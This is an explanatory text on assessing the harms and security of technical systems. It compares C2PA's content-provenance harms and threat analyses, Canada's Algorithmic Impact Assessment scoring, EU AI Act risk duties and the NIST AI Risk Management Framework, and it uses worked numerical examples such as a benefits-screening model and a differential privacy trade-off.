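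Someone who steals a signing key can attach a false record to any picture, and the record will pass every check until the owner revokes the key and viewers' software receives the revocation. The thief can't impersonate other signers. C2PA recommends that signers keep keys in hardware that never releases them and avoid using one key for several purposes.

Stripping a record is much easier. An attacker downloads a picture, deletes the whole manifest and reposts the picture. Software can detect a partial deletion because the hashes no longer match, but it has nothing to check when the entire manifest is gone. C2PA suggests keeping copies of manifests in online repositories, where software could find the right one through a soft binding, a link such as a watermark or digital fingerprint that doesn't require an exact match.

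C2PA rated harms on five scales but left likelihood and risk out of the security analysis because they vary between deployments. That is a fair reason, but as a result the documents don't show whether C2PA considers a stolen key more urgent than an exposed activist.

### The two lists side by side

| Problem | Harms table | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs false pictures with a stolen key | No separate entry | Yes |
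| A malicious file takes over a viewer's computer | No | Yes |
| Someone uses a legitimate photo editor to add a misleading record | Yes | Yes |
| Someone tracks who views a picture | Yes | Yes, in later versions |
| Someone recovers information that the creator removed | Yes, from old copies in repositories | Yes, by guessing it |
| A photographer's old phone can't create records | Yes | No |
| Viewers reject a genuine picture without a record | Yes | Only if an attacker removed the record |

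The last two problems can occur even when every security control works. Suppose a villager uses an old phone to film an assault by soldiers. The video has no manifest, but nobody has stolen a key and the signatures on all other videos are valid. An official can still ask why this video, unlike those from the national broadcaster, has no proof of origin. C2PA hopes Content Credentials will make it harder to dismiss real footage as fake, but it acknowledges that they could also lead courts and the public to expect forensic proof from witnesses who can't supply it.

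Misuse of a photo editor is on both lists because the harms team took the example from the security analysis, but the two teams treated it differently. The security analysts advised toolmakers to sign only the kinds of assertion their product is meant to make, so that a customer can't add a false identity to a camera's record. The harms team rated the resulting misinformation moderate in severity but high in scale, and said tools should help viewers judge a picture's history for themselves.

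A later version of C2PA's security analysis also showed how an attacker could undo one of the harms team's remedies. *Due Diligence Actions*, C2PA's December 2021 list of mitigations, had offered redaction, or deleting sensitive assertions, as a way to protect anonymity. Redaction overwrites an assertion with zeros but leaves its hash in the signed record. If the assertion gave the place where a picture was taken, the attacker could hash each likely place until one matched. The defense is to add a random value of at least 16 bytes, called a salt, to each assertion before hashing it. The attacker would then also have to guess the salt, which has at least 2^128 possible values, far too many to try.

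### Security measures that create harms

A salt doesn't help if an old copy of the manifest survives elsewhere, and the repositories that protect against stripping can keep such copies. If the photographer at the demonstration deletes her location from the published record, a repository may still hold the original record, and software that looks up the picture could reattach it. Both teams identified this problem. The harms team's remedies are to make repositories optional and let creators delete what is in them.

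Revoking a stolen key can hurt honest signers. C2PA gives the example of a system that signs 1,000 images a day and whose owner takes seven days to deal with a breach. All 7,000 genuine images from that week become untrusted along with the attacker's. C2PA therefore advises organizations that sign a lot of content to split the signing among several keys. But it also advises them to have many people share each certificate, so that nobody can identify a photographer from a certificate that few others use.

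These two pieces of advice conflict. Suppose 50 photographers at a news agency take those 1,000 pictures, in equal numbers. If they all share one key, a week-long breach affects 7,000 pictures, but a picture's certificate shows only that the photographer is one of 50 people. If they split ten keys equally, a week-long breach of one key affects only 700 pictures, but the certificate narrows the photographer down to one of five.

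Using a new certificate for every picture avoids much of the conflict. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that anyone can link signatures made with the same certificate, even if the certificate doesn't name its owner. Google used single-use certificates for its Pixel 10 phone, but a small publisher might not be able to afford the extra infrastructure they require.

The trust list created the clearest conflict between security and access. In 2021, C2PA let people who couldn't get a standard certificate sign their own, and it didn't require anyone to use a particular list of trusted authorities. Since version 2.0, software and devices have needed a certificate that traces back to C2PA's list to produce trusted records, and they can no longer sign on behalf of a person or organization. The list makes it harder for a forger to pass as a trusted source, and C2PA counts it among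 its protections against misinformation. C2PA also admits that the list may add barriers for individuals and small organizations, such as small newspapers.

### What the harms work changed

Language support is the change most likely to have come from the harms review. In 2021 C2PA wrote beside the entry on language discrimination that it would add translation features after version 1.0, and it added them in version 1.3. The guidance for toolmakers also closely matches the harms table. For example, C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their records and decide which ones the public can search. The harms review therefore probably influenced the guidance, though toolmakers don't have to follow the recommendation.

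The effect on privacy is harder to judge. Version 2.0 barred explicit personal information from the standard's own assertions, which C2PA lists as a mitigation. But Version 2.0 also moved the rules for expressing identity out of the core standard. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a separate draft specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group, describes how named people can prove control of a digital identity and record their role in making a file. A tool can therefore still put a photographer's name in the record.

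C2PA seems to promise creators less control over their records than it once did. In an early specification, it wrote that creators and publishers "always have control over whether provenance data is included". In a later one, *Content Credentials*, it only "strongly encouraged" toolmakers to offer control over certain data. The later wording is more realistic, since C2PA can't supervise every camera maker, but it lets toolmakers decide whether to offer that control.

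C2PA updated the harms tables in June 2024 and was still publishing them with version 2.4 of the specification. All 170 ratings are the same as in its *Initial Adoption Assessment* from December 2021, although C2PA had predicted that they would probably change once people used real products. It rewrote one entry on exclusion to mention the difficulty of getting onto the trust list, but kept the severity at moderate. It also added four unrated entries to the list of mitigations, including one about generative AI tools that require users to sign in and then put their personal information into the record.

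Some remedies had made no visible progress. In 2021 C2PA was developing guidance on basic implementations that would make the standard more accessible to community and independent media. In 2024 it used the same words to describe that guidance as still in development.

The security analysis changed more. In the first version, C2PA listed threats to provenance data but none aimed at identifying creators. A later version advised toolmakers to warn anonymous journalists if a product wasn't safe for them, and to show abuse victims how to turn off records that could help someone track them. A revision after the 2.0 changes listed tracking viewers and identifying creators as separate threats. The harms team had listed viewer tracking in 2021, so its work may have prompted C2PA to add that threat, but C2PA does not credit it.

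### Outside criticism

Adam Shostack, who refined the four questions of threat modeling, may also have been an influence. In *C2PA Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he reviewed an early version of the security analysis and found it readable and reasonably complete. He thought it covered threats "to the system" while the harms documents covered threats "via the system", and he found the relationship between C2PA's documents complicated.

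Shostack also asked for a diagram, a discussion of non-repudiation, and more attention to linkability, the ability to tell that the same person took two pictures. A journalist might want readers to connect all her news photographs with each other, but not with pictures of her family from the same camera. The 2021 harms table mostly covered what the assertions reveal, and the first security analysis left personal information to the harms team, so neither described how a reused certificate could expose someone. Later versions cover all three points. He had spoken to someone involved in the work, but that doesn't prove his review prompted the changes.

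The World Privacy Forum, a research group, argues in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the standard not only labels content but also produces detailed, machine-readable data about creators that many systems can collect and exchange. A photographer who agrees to a record in one app may have little idea where it will end up, so the preview that C2PA recommends would only partly protect her.

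In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, including a mathematical examination of its core protocols, and conclude that the specifications fall short. This adds to the danger of overconfidence, which C2PA had already rated high on every scale. Viewers may trust a valid record too much even when the cryptography works, and their trust is even more misplaced if an attacker can defeat it.

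## Impact assessments required by law: Canada and the European Union

Canadian federal departments must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The European Union's AI Act includes comparable duties, although these don't apply yet. By contrast, Microsoft's Harms Modeling and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are voluntary. C2PA's members also chose to assess their own standard, and nobody could make them revise the ratings.

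Canada's rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is not quite a law. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how departments manage themselves, and the Secretariat is its staff. In a legal article that uses the directive as its example, Mabkhout writes that such instruments guide officials' discretion but have no truly binding legal status. The Treasury Board can penalize a department that ignores the directive, but it is less clear what an applicant could do in court about a missing assessment.

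Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers administrative decisions, those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, whether a system makes the decision or only helps an official make it. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

### Canada's questionnaire

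The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program is responsible for its assessment, unless the head of the department names someone else. The current instructions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* recommend a team that knows the program, its clients, the data and the design of the system. The team must consult the department's lawyers and should also involve privacy officials and specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for checking how a policy's effects vary with people's gender, age, disability and other characteristics.

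The team answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when the department publishes the results on a government website. After that, the department must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The sample questions below paraphrase the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

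| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the program serve equity-denied groups? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the process be difficult to explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, social assistance, employment or other listed matters? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the department reverse the effects of a decision? |
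| Data | 16 | 55 | Will the system combine data from several sources? |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did you consult the clients the system will affect most? |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Can clients challenge a decision? |

The first six areas add up to the raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169. The last two make up the mitigation score, with a maximum of 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which in whole points means 62 or more, the department takes 15% off the raw score. Below that it takes off nothing:

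- Mitigation score of 62 or more: final score = raw score × 0.85
- Mitigation score of 61 or less: final score = raw score

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III (high) covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers 76% to 100%.

The weights are debatable. A system can receive more points for the data it handles than for its effects on people. A department can also get the full deduction without consulting anyone, because the de-risking questions alone are worth 67 points.

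When a team doesn't know an answer, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a protection it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means the team records an unknown danger as the smallest one available. A few of the revised questions offer a better choice. For example, a team asked whether the training data are representative or contain biases can answer "unsure" and must then explain why.

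### Scoring a benefits-screening model

Suppose a department wants to screen applications for a disability benefit. A vendor trains a model on past decisions. The model refuses applications it scores as clearly ineligible and passes the rest to officers. The answers and points in this example are invented, but the maximums and scoring rules are current.

| Area | Main answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
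| Project | The program serves disabled people, attracts public scrutiny and could be a target for fraud | 13 of 22 |
| System | A vendor developed and configured it, and no manual process is ready if it fails | 8 of 17 |
| Algorithm | The method is a trade secret and difficult to explain | 9 of 15 |
| Decision | Social assistance and economic interests | 2 of 8 |
| Impact | The system makes some decisions itself, and a wrongful refusal could cause months of financial hardship | 33 of 52 |
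| Data | The system combines personal information from several sources and connects to other computer systems | 31 of 55 |
| Total | | 96 of 169 |

A raw score of 96 is 56.8% of the maximum, which is Level III. The department earns 5 points for consultations and 56 for its other mitigation measures. This mitigation total of 61 is 79.2% of the maximum, just short of what is needed for the deduction, so the score stays at Level III.

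The system's level would drop if one answer changed. The department had said that it didn't design security into the system from the start. If it goes back and does so, and the question is worth one point, as a combined question on security and privacy was in an older version of the tool, the mitigation score rises to 62, or 80.5%. The department can then take 15% off the raw score. That leaves 81.6 points, or 48.3%, which puts the system at Level II.

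The difference matters to applicants. The requirements below come from the directive's 2023 text, which the Treasury Board has since amended and renumbered.

| Requirement | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | At least one qualified expert reviews the system, and the department publishes the review or a plain-language summary | The same |
| Notice | A plain-language notice wherever people apply | The same, plus published documentation about the system |
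| Human decision | The system can decide without direct human involvement | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and training courses |
| Approval to operate | None | The head of the department |

At either level, the department must publish the final assessment, monitor results and tell applicants how to challenge a decision. At Level III, it must also give a meaningful explanation to anyone it refuses. The department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of obtaining expert review.

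Better security doesn't affect whether the model refuses the wrong people, yet in this example it means the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision on each refusal. The rule gives the same deduction for any 62 points, whether or not the measures that earned them address the system's worst risks.

The jump comes from the all-or-nothing threshold. One extra point of risk raises the score by about 0.6 percentage points, whereas the last point of mitigation lowered it by 8.5. The deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II when its raw score is between about 86 and 99, and it can also lower the level in similar ranges just above the other two boundaries. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would shrink the jump.

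Having the department answer the questions twice offers some protection. At the design stage, it can earn mitigation points for measures it only plans to take, because the questions begin with "Will you". Before launch they begin with "Have you", and the department should lose the points for any plan it has abandoned. But the same department answers both times, so the check depends on its honesty, on the expert reviewers and on anyone who asks for the supporting documents. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that Level I systems need no peer review, so the check is weaker for them.

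### Security in the Canadian assessment

The Secretariat asks several questions about security: whether the team designed it in from the start, whether malicious actors are especially likely to target the system, whether there is a process to grant, monitor and revoke access, how highly the government classifies the input data, and whether the system connects to any others. Some procedural questions are also relevant to security, such as those about logs of overrides and model changes, which make it harder for an official to deny having interfered.

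These questions produce a rough profile of the system, not a threat model. A team can say that fraudsters might target the disability model without working out how. An analyst using STRIDE would look for specific threats, such as tampering, where a clerk could alter past decisions before the vendor trains on them, and information disclosure, where someone could copy medical records from a connected database.

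Canada handles security risk assessment through a separate process. Under the directive's 2023 text, departments must assess security risks during development and set up safeguards in line with the Policy on Government Security. In its guide on scope, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists the security assessment and the privacy impact assessment as separate documents that a department may have to update when it changes a system.

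The security assessment is kept separate for a good reason, since publishing a department's weaknesses would help attackers. But the impact level then takes almost no account of what the security team finds. If the team discovered that an outsider could change applicants' medical records, the department might have to change only the questionnaire answer about malicious actors.

### Provider and deployer in the European Union

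The AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. The duties discussed here apply to high-risk systems, which include many that help decide who gets a public benefit, a job or a loan.

Under Article 9, the provider must manage risk throughout the system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use, and evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It should remove or reduce risks through design where it can, then add controls for those that remain and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system and consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

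Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. For cybersecurity, the provider must make the system resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the system needs defenses against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

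Article 9 covers harm from intended use and misuse, and Article 15 covers harm from malfunctions and attacks, though a provider will often have to consider the same problem under both. Together they cover all four routes to harm. The European Union thus makes one organization responsible for both security harms and other harms, but it doesn't specify whether the same staff should look for both.

Article 27 separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and organizations that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure are exempt.

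Before first using a system, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system in its own work
- how long and how often it will do so
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those groups could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. The deployer doesn't need to repeat any work already covered by a data protection impact assessment. The Act also requires the European Commission's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire.

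This list of deployers leaves a large gap. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the vendor of the résumé-screening tool from the earlier example would have duties under Articles 9 and 15. A public hospital that used the tool would also need a fundamental rights assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though applicants to both could lose interviews for the same bad reason. Data protection law might still require the private employer to do its own assessment.

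### When design and use cause harm together

Responsibility is harder to divide when neither the provider nor the deployer would have caused the harm alone. Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 applications a week. The provider's model recommends refusing 150 of them, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong. Officers are supposed to check every recommended refusal, but they have time to check only 60 and approve the other 90 refusals without reading them. If the errors are evenly spread and the officers catch every error in the cases they check, 30 eligible people a week are wrongly refused a benefit.

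| Change | Recommended refusals | Wrong recommendations | Unread refusals | Eligible people refused each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| Provider halves the errors | 125 | 25 | 65 | 13 |
| Agency doubles the checks | 150 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Either organization could prevent more than half of the wrongful refusals, and each could reasonably blame the other for the rest. The provider knows the error rate but not how many officers the agency employs. Article 9 limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider can warn agencies against rushed checks but can't hire officers for them.

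The agency knows its own staffing but depends on the provider for the rest. If the provider reports only an overall error rate, the agency can't tell whether most of the 30 people have, say, a mental illness that the model handles badly. Article 13 of the Act requires providers to report performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which gives them some discretion to omit it. In similar cases, the agency can also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but that assessment would probably contain nothing about this office's workload.

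After launch, the Act brings the two closer together. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to believe it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and suspend its use. Providers must collect and analyze information about how their systems perform in practice. These duties should work fairly well for a visible fault in the model, but they are less likely to catch the unread refusals, which an agency could easily regard as a staffing problem and never report. An agency takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but not if it only rushes the checks.

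Security can also depend on both organizations. Even if the provider builds a model that resists every attack listed in Article 15, the agency may let 40 caseworkers share a password. Article 27 doesn't specifically require the agency to assess security, but data protection law requires it to secure personal data. As in Canada, part of the security work therefore falls under a separate process.

As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. In 2026, lawmakers moved the date for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. They also moved the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Article 27 therefore takes effect on December 2, 2027. In their *Guide de mise en oeuvre de l'AI Act* (2025), the French industry associations Cigref and Numeum told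 companies and public administrations to expect a gradual introduction over two years. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect on schedule in February 2025.

Public bodies can assess their systems before the law requires it, as Amsterdam did when it checked a welfare-fraud model for bias, but evidence of how compulsory assessments work has to come from Canada.

### Canadian assessments in practice

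Compliance started slowly. An early article about the questionnaire, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. By November 2025, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* included assessments of systems for study permit extensions and for work permits under a youth exchange program, among others.

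The number of published assessments can't show how well departments comply, because a system without an assessment doesn't appear on the portal. Measuring compliance would require a list of every automated system in use. People consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat during the directive's third review asked for such a list to be made public, along with stronger oversight and assessments that were better and easier to find. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

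The next review suggests that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still had trouble checking compliance. *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system met the directive's requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance.

A published assessment may also contain very little, as with Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts Employment Insurance claims. Officers recalculate a person's benefits when new information arrives, which has led to about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013 and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefits, lower them or leave them unchanged. The department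 can then close the claims with no predicted change and give officers more time for the others. It checks a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and officers do the full recalculation if the claimant asks about the file.

The department used an older version of the questionnaire and got a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a result of Level I. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 risk points. Using several data sources and connecting to other computer systems added four points each. The ratings for rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment added only one point each, because the department chose "little to no impact" for each of them.

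The department based its economic rating on two points: the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and the worst case is a person who should get a higher benefit but whom the model puts in the "no change" group. This is not very reassuring, because the 90% could mean two things. If 90% of the claims that the model would close really are unchanged, then 10,000 of every 100,000 closed claims were paid too much or too little. If instead the model recognizes 90% of the unchanged claims, the figure doesn't show how many underpaid people it misses. The department gave no number for them.

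These people would also find it hard to protect themselves. An officer will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but a Level I system requires no notice, so many claimants may not know to ask.

Other answers look careless. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain its ratings for reversibility and duration, for rights and freedoms, and for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It used another paragraph for both health and the environment. It answered that people who claim unemployment benefits were not particularly vulnerable, and it consulted nobody outside the federal government. When asked what criteria the model uses to evaluate people's data, it named only the type of model (a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees) and the source of the data. Even at Level I, a department is supposed to publish a general explanation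 of the criteria and the main factors behind a decision.

Some of the department's answers about security contradict each other. It said that the system exchanges data with other computer systems, which added four risk points, but also that the system is closed, with no connections to any other, which earned a mitigation point. It claimed another point for building in security and privacy from the start, but admitted that it had no process for granting, monitoring and revoking access.

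One poor assessment doesn't show that most are poor, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed the tool since then. An earlier edition had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the revised version is longer and more demanding. Departments must now consider what happens to people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, whether it performs equally well for different groups, and which clients will suffer most. If they don't consult those clients, they must explain why. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team behind the questionnaire considers it a work in progress and has changed the scoring, so a Level I rating from an old version may not mean the same as one from a new version.

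### Impacts and harms

In the Research Money article, the researcher McKelvey criticized the questionnaire format, which may limit how well the tool can evaluate a system, and the impact score, which leaves room for interpretation. Better questions would help with both. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). After studying the history of impact assessment in other fields, they argued that institutions construct impacts in order to evaluate something, so impacts are not simply facts that an assessor discovers.

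Suppose a dam reduces the number of fish in a river and a family goes hungry as a result. The family's hunger is a harm, while the impact an assessor records might be a 40% fall in the fish population. That number could be accurate and useful, but somebody chose to count fish instead of meals, and somebody else might have chosen differently. Metcalf and colleagues point out that every field has its own expectations about what counts as an impact, who measures it and who can demand changes. They warn that organizations assessing algorithms may choose measures they find easy to understand but that are too distant from what people experience.

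The Employment Insurance assessment fits this description well. The harm is that an unemployed person gets less money than the law allows. The assessment records this impact as one point, for "little to no" economic effect. If the department gives the same rating, the score stays the same whether the model misses ten such people or ten thousand.

Metcalf and colleagues recommend that impact assessments use measures as close as possible to the actual harms, and that affected communities and people with different kinds of expertise help choose them. For the insurance model, the most obvious measure would be the number of underpaid claimants in a random sample of the claims marked "no change". The department already checks such claims by hand, so it could probably publish this figure at little extra cost. Claimants might suggest other measures, such as how many people fall behind on rent while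 they wait for a correction.

Cruder measures have a practical advantage. The Secretariat needs a rule that about 97 institutions can apply to very different programs, and a common score can automatically trigger peer review or a human decision. A careful written account of harms could do that only if someone judged it. Departments can use the score for this purpose without accepting it as a description of what happens to people.

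A poor assessment can also be useful if it is public. Anyone can read that the insurance department called its system both connected and closed, or that it rated the economic impact as minimal while describing how people could lose money. A journalist could ask how many underpaid claims the spot checks found. A group representing unemployed workers could use the department's own answers to argue that the model belongs at a higher level. Without the published record, outsiders might not know about the model.

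This reply is persuasive but incomplete, because Metcalf and colleagues also ask who can demand changes, and publication alone doesn't give anyone that power. The directive lets clients challenge the decisions they receive but gives them no comparable way to challenge the assessment. A claimant whose file the department closes without notice may never learn that there was a decision to contest.

The public record will probably contain less in the EU than in Canada. Public authorities will have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the fundamental rights assessment, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a non-public section. Banks and insurers will report their results to the market surveillance authority but won't have to publish them, so a rejected loan applicant may have no assessment to cite.

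## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its seven trustworthiness characteristics

The AI Risk Management Framework is a general guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. Unlike Canada's directive and the AI Act, it is voluntary, and organizations can use only parts of it. More than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

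The framework covers attacks, accidents, misuse and harm from ordinary use in a single document. It lists 72 outcomes for organizations to aim for, and only one mentions security.

### Risk, harm and tolerance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Microsoft's guidance for very large systems rejects this traditional approach.

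NIST distinguishes harm to people, to organizations and to ecosystems. A hospital might, for example, buy a model that estimates each patient's chance of becoming seriously ill overnight, so that nurses know whom to check most often. If a patient's score is far too low, she could die, which would be harm to a person whether or not anyone sued. The hospital could also lose a lawsuit over her death, which would be harm to an organization. If every hospital in the region used the same model, a faulty update could disrupt the regional health system, which would be harm to an ecosystem. NIST also puts damage to the natural environment in this category.

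NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will bear to achieve its goals, within legal limits. NIST tells organizations to safely stop developing or using a system that is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, but each organization judges whether its own system has reached that point.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST sorts the 72 outcomes into four functions.

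| Function | Purpose | Outcomes | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and habits for handling risk | 19 | Make an executive responsible for the decision to use the model |
| Map | Understand the system's purpose, setting and likely effects | 18 | Learn that the vendor developed the model on patients in large cities |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 22 | Compare the scores with what happened to its own patients |
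| Manage | Rank the risks and respond to them | 13 | Delay using the model on wards where the scores are unreliable |

The Govern function applies throughout. NIST expects most organizations to move from Govern to Map, and then to decide whether to build or use the system at all. After that, they can take the functions in any order, and should revisit them as the system and its uses change. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome, but NIST says it is not a checklist. Microsoft has adopted the four functions for its responsible-AI work.

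Map, Measure and Manage address much the same issues as the four questions of threat modeling. In Manage, an organization can reduce, avoid, transfer or accept a risk, which are also Shostack's options. Govern has no close equivalent among the questions, since a threat-modeling team can answer all four without deciding who has the authority to cancel the product.

### The seven characteristics

To judge whether a system is trustworthy, NIST uses seven characteristics. The table paraphrases its definitions and applies them to the hospital's model.

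| Characteristic | Meaning | Failure without an adversary | Failure with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it keeps doing so under expected conditions | The model misjudges rural patients because it learned from city patients | Someone plants false records in the training data |
| Safe | The system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | A sensor comes loose and the screen still shows the patient as stable | Someone alters a patient's readings so that no alarm sounds |
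| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorized people and copes with unexpected events | The model fails to restart after a power cut | A thief copies the model and its training data |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get suitable information about the system and its output, and hold someone responsible | Nobody recorded which version of the model produced a score | An employee deletes the log to hide a change |
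| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached a result and what the result means | A nurse can't tell whether "70" means a 70% chance or a rank among patients | No typical example |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | The model infers a pregnancy and displays it on a shared screen | Someone queries the model repeatedly to learn whether a neighbor was a patient |
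| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The developers and users address harmful bias and discrimination | Scores are too low for a group that doctors have often overlooked | Someone corrupts the records of one group to lower its scores |

Better security would prevent most of the failures in the last column but almost none of those in the column before it. NIST says a highly secure system is still undesirable if it is unfair, and so is a secure, private and transparent system if it is inaccurate.

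"Secure and resilient" covers more than protection from attackers. NIST defines security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, much as threat modelers do, but resilience includes recovery from accidents. NIST also extends resilience to unexpected use, abuse and misuse of a model, though it gives little detail. The characteristic could arguably cover the abusive partner with the smart speaker, who had permission to use every function. The pedestrian detector that fails in snow belongs under "valid and reliable", which includes robustness, meaning steady performance in varied circumstances.

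NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes validity as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows it in a diagram as the base for the other characteristics. If the hospital's scores were no better than chance, encrypting or explaining them would do little good. The diagram places accountability and transparency alongside all the others, since it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, fair or secure.

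A model is valid only for a particular use. Suppose the vendor tests the model by checking whether it predicts which patients doctors moved to intensive care. The model could do very well on that test and still miss patients whom doctors should have moved but didn't. The vendor would have validated the model for predicting doctors' decisions, but the hospital needs it to predict which patients will become ill.

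### Three categories of bias

NIST would probably call the overlooking of these patients systemic bias, which can exist in data sets, in an organization's ordinary practices and in society. Computational and statistical bias is a systematic error in the data or the algorithm, often because the sample doesn't represent the population. The shortage of rural patients in the training data is an example. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information, as when a nurse sees a low score and takes a patient's complaint of chest pain less seriously.

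All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate, but they need different remedies. Adding records from rural hospitals should reduce the sampling error. Adding more records of patients whom doctors overlooked would reinforce the same mistake in the model, so someone would have to find out what happened to those patients. Neither change would help the nurse who trusts the screen too much. She might need training, or a display that shows how uncertain the score is.

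The bias categories describe where a bias is, not whether an attacker introduced it. NIST also cautions that reducing harmful bias doesn't guarantee fairness. For example, a system may make balanced predictions for different groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities.

### A privacy protection that hides a small group

The seven characteristics can conflict. One of NIST's examples is a privacy technique that makes results less accurate when data are sparse. The hospital might face this problem when it reports to the vendor how often patients in different ethnic groups became seriously ill. The vendor has agreed to correct the model for any group with a rate above 15%. Last year, 1,000 of 10,000 patients in the majority (10%) and 8 of 40 in a small minority (20%) became seriously ill.

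Someone who already knew the outcomes of 39 of the 40 minority patients could use the exact numbers to work out the last patient's outcome. The hospital therefore uses differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a result so that no individual has much influence on it. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Changing one patient's outcome can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

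For a simple count, the hospital can achieve this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, where the noise has an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise averages 10 patients for both groups, which is 0.1% of a group of 10,000 but 25% of a group of 40.

The vendor will overlook the minority if the noise lowers its count from 8 to 6 or less, since 6 out of 40 is exactly 15%. The probability of this is ½ × e^(−2ε).

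| ε | Most that one patient can multiply a result's probability | Average error in the majority's rate | Average error in the minority's rate | Chance that the vendor overlooks the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.01 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.02 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.1 percentage points | 25 percentage points | 41% |

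With the strongest protection in the table, the vendor has a 41% chance of leaving the minority's scores uncorrected. The noise would almost never lead it to the wrong conclusion about the majority. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would see 10.04% and have no reason to investigate.

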